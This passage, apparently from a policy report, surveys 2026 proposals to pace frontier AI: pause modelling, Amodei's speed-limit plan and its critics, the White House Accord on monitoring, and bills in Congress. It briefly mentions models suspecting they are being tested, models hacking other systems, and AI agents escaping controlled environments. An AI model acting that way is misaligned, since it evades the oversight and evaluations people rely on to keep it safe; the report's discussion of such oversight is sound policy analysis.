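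Gan's results also favour pausing early. In the main scenario, a one-year pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, when waiting means keeping a very dangerous model. The later pause that Bostrom prefers is clearly better in Gan's scenario only if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge becomes useless. Even then, pausing in the tenth month leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

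All these results assume that the company obeys and that the danger ends when the final AI arrives. If people could still lose control of it afterwards, the total risk would be higher.

### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the access an employee would have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
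- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step needs help from governments, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) give companies legal advice on this problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

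Amodei had already asked the government for more in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes:

1. Companies assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
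2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Every frontier company has embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies meet safety thresholds before they make their models more capable.

The waiting period is his "speed limit", meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. The safety thresholds resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, because both let companies go further only as the evidence allows. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

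### Too weak, unworkable or self-serving

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and says nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Gan's results support him: in Gan's scenario, companies have to use models 21 months old to delay progress by a year, whereas Amodei asks for a wait of two or three months. Researchers would also keep working with the previous model while they waited. The speed limit is easier to defend as time to examine a model before it helps build its successor.

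Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, say that judging models one at a time cannot work because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The objection is stronger when models suspect they are being tested. It applies to Amodei's risk assessments, tests and safety thresholds, and to the risk cap that the AI Futures Project proposed in August. It applies much less to the waiting period or minimum shares of compute, because auditors can enforce those without knowing how dangerous a model is.

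Other critics think Amodei's plan would mainly help Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. The evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

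These ties are a good reason for governments to choose and pay the evaluators, but they don't show that METR's work is biased. Its finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace hardly helped a company that was calling for a slowdown. The complaint about costs is stronger against rules that cover every developer than against rules for frontier models, because those models already cost far more than most new companies can spend.

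Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei's essay asks for nearly the opposite. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a better test than asking about its motives.

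### What companies have done voluntarily

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic now has embedded evaluators and that, after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI promised to let evaluators in. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

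Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Like AISI's pause, this supports the case for short delays with a definite task, though the number doesn't measure how serious the problems were. Six weeks is about a ninth of the one-year delay that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could accept.

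Anthropic has also adopted its own speed limit, but it waits only 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants Congress to require. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the rule exempts safety and security research, and that Anthropic decides what counts as either. Outsiders can't check the training delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. The delay is probably real, since the company had already told investors about it in an October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

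Amodei believes that voluntary steps spread because companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, whose success also speeds up everyone else. It may spread cheap practices, such as publishing safety tests, but is less likely to spread a long delay, because a company that delayed would lose customers as well as time.

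### The White House Accord

The Trump administration also prefers voluntary rules. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to give the government early access to new models for a voluntary review, which he had shortened from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Microsoft, whose chief executive had backed Amodei's call, did not sign.

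Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking other systems. It also agreed to set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

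According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the first deadline the companies set is 31 December, by which each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

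The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no date by which to finish. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord has no common auditor or method, so companies can choose different auditors and tests. A company could therefore meet every deadline without learning much about its models.

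The Accord doesn't limit how fast companies improve their models. It may still make a later slowdown easier, because all of the AI Futures Project's options except perhaps the pause depend on auditors who know how a company works from the inside. Those auditors would need access to records of how the company uses its chips, and the companies haven't promised that access.

### Bills in Congress

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before using advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

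The pause would resemble the AI Futures Project's first option, but would last until the rules were ready. The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban, though American companies would have to stop even if other countries had not yet agreed. If the department took several years to write its rules, the United States could lose its lead.

The ban might also cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily gain that ability. It also includes any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "superintelligence" usually implies much more than matching human performance. A regulator could decide that today's best models already match people on a broad range of tasks,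 and the new department would then have to supervise their destruction. A narrower definition would avoid that, but it would let companies get closer to the systems that the bill's supporters fear.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees back the bill, but that it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Milder rules have broader support. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up work on existing AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which he thinks would help the United States restrain China while American companies take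 more care.

Any bill that the present Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
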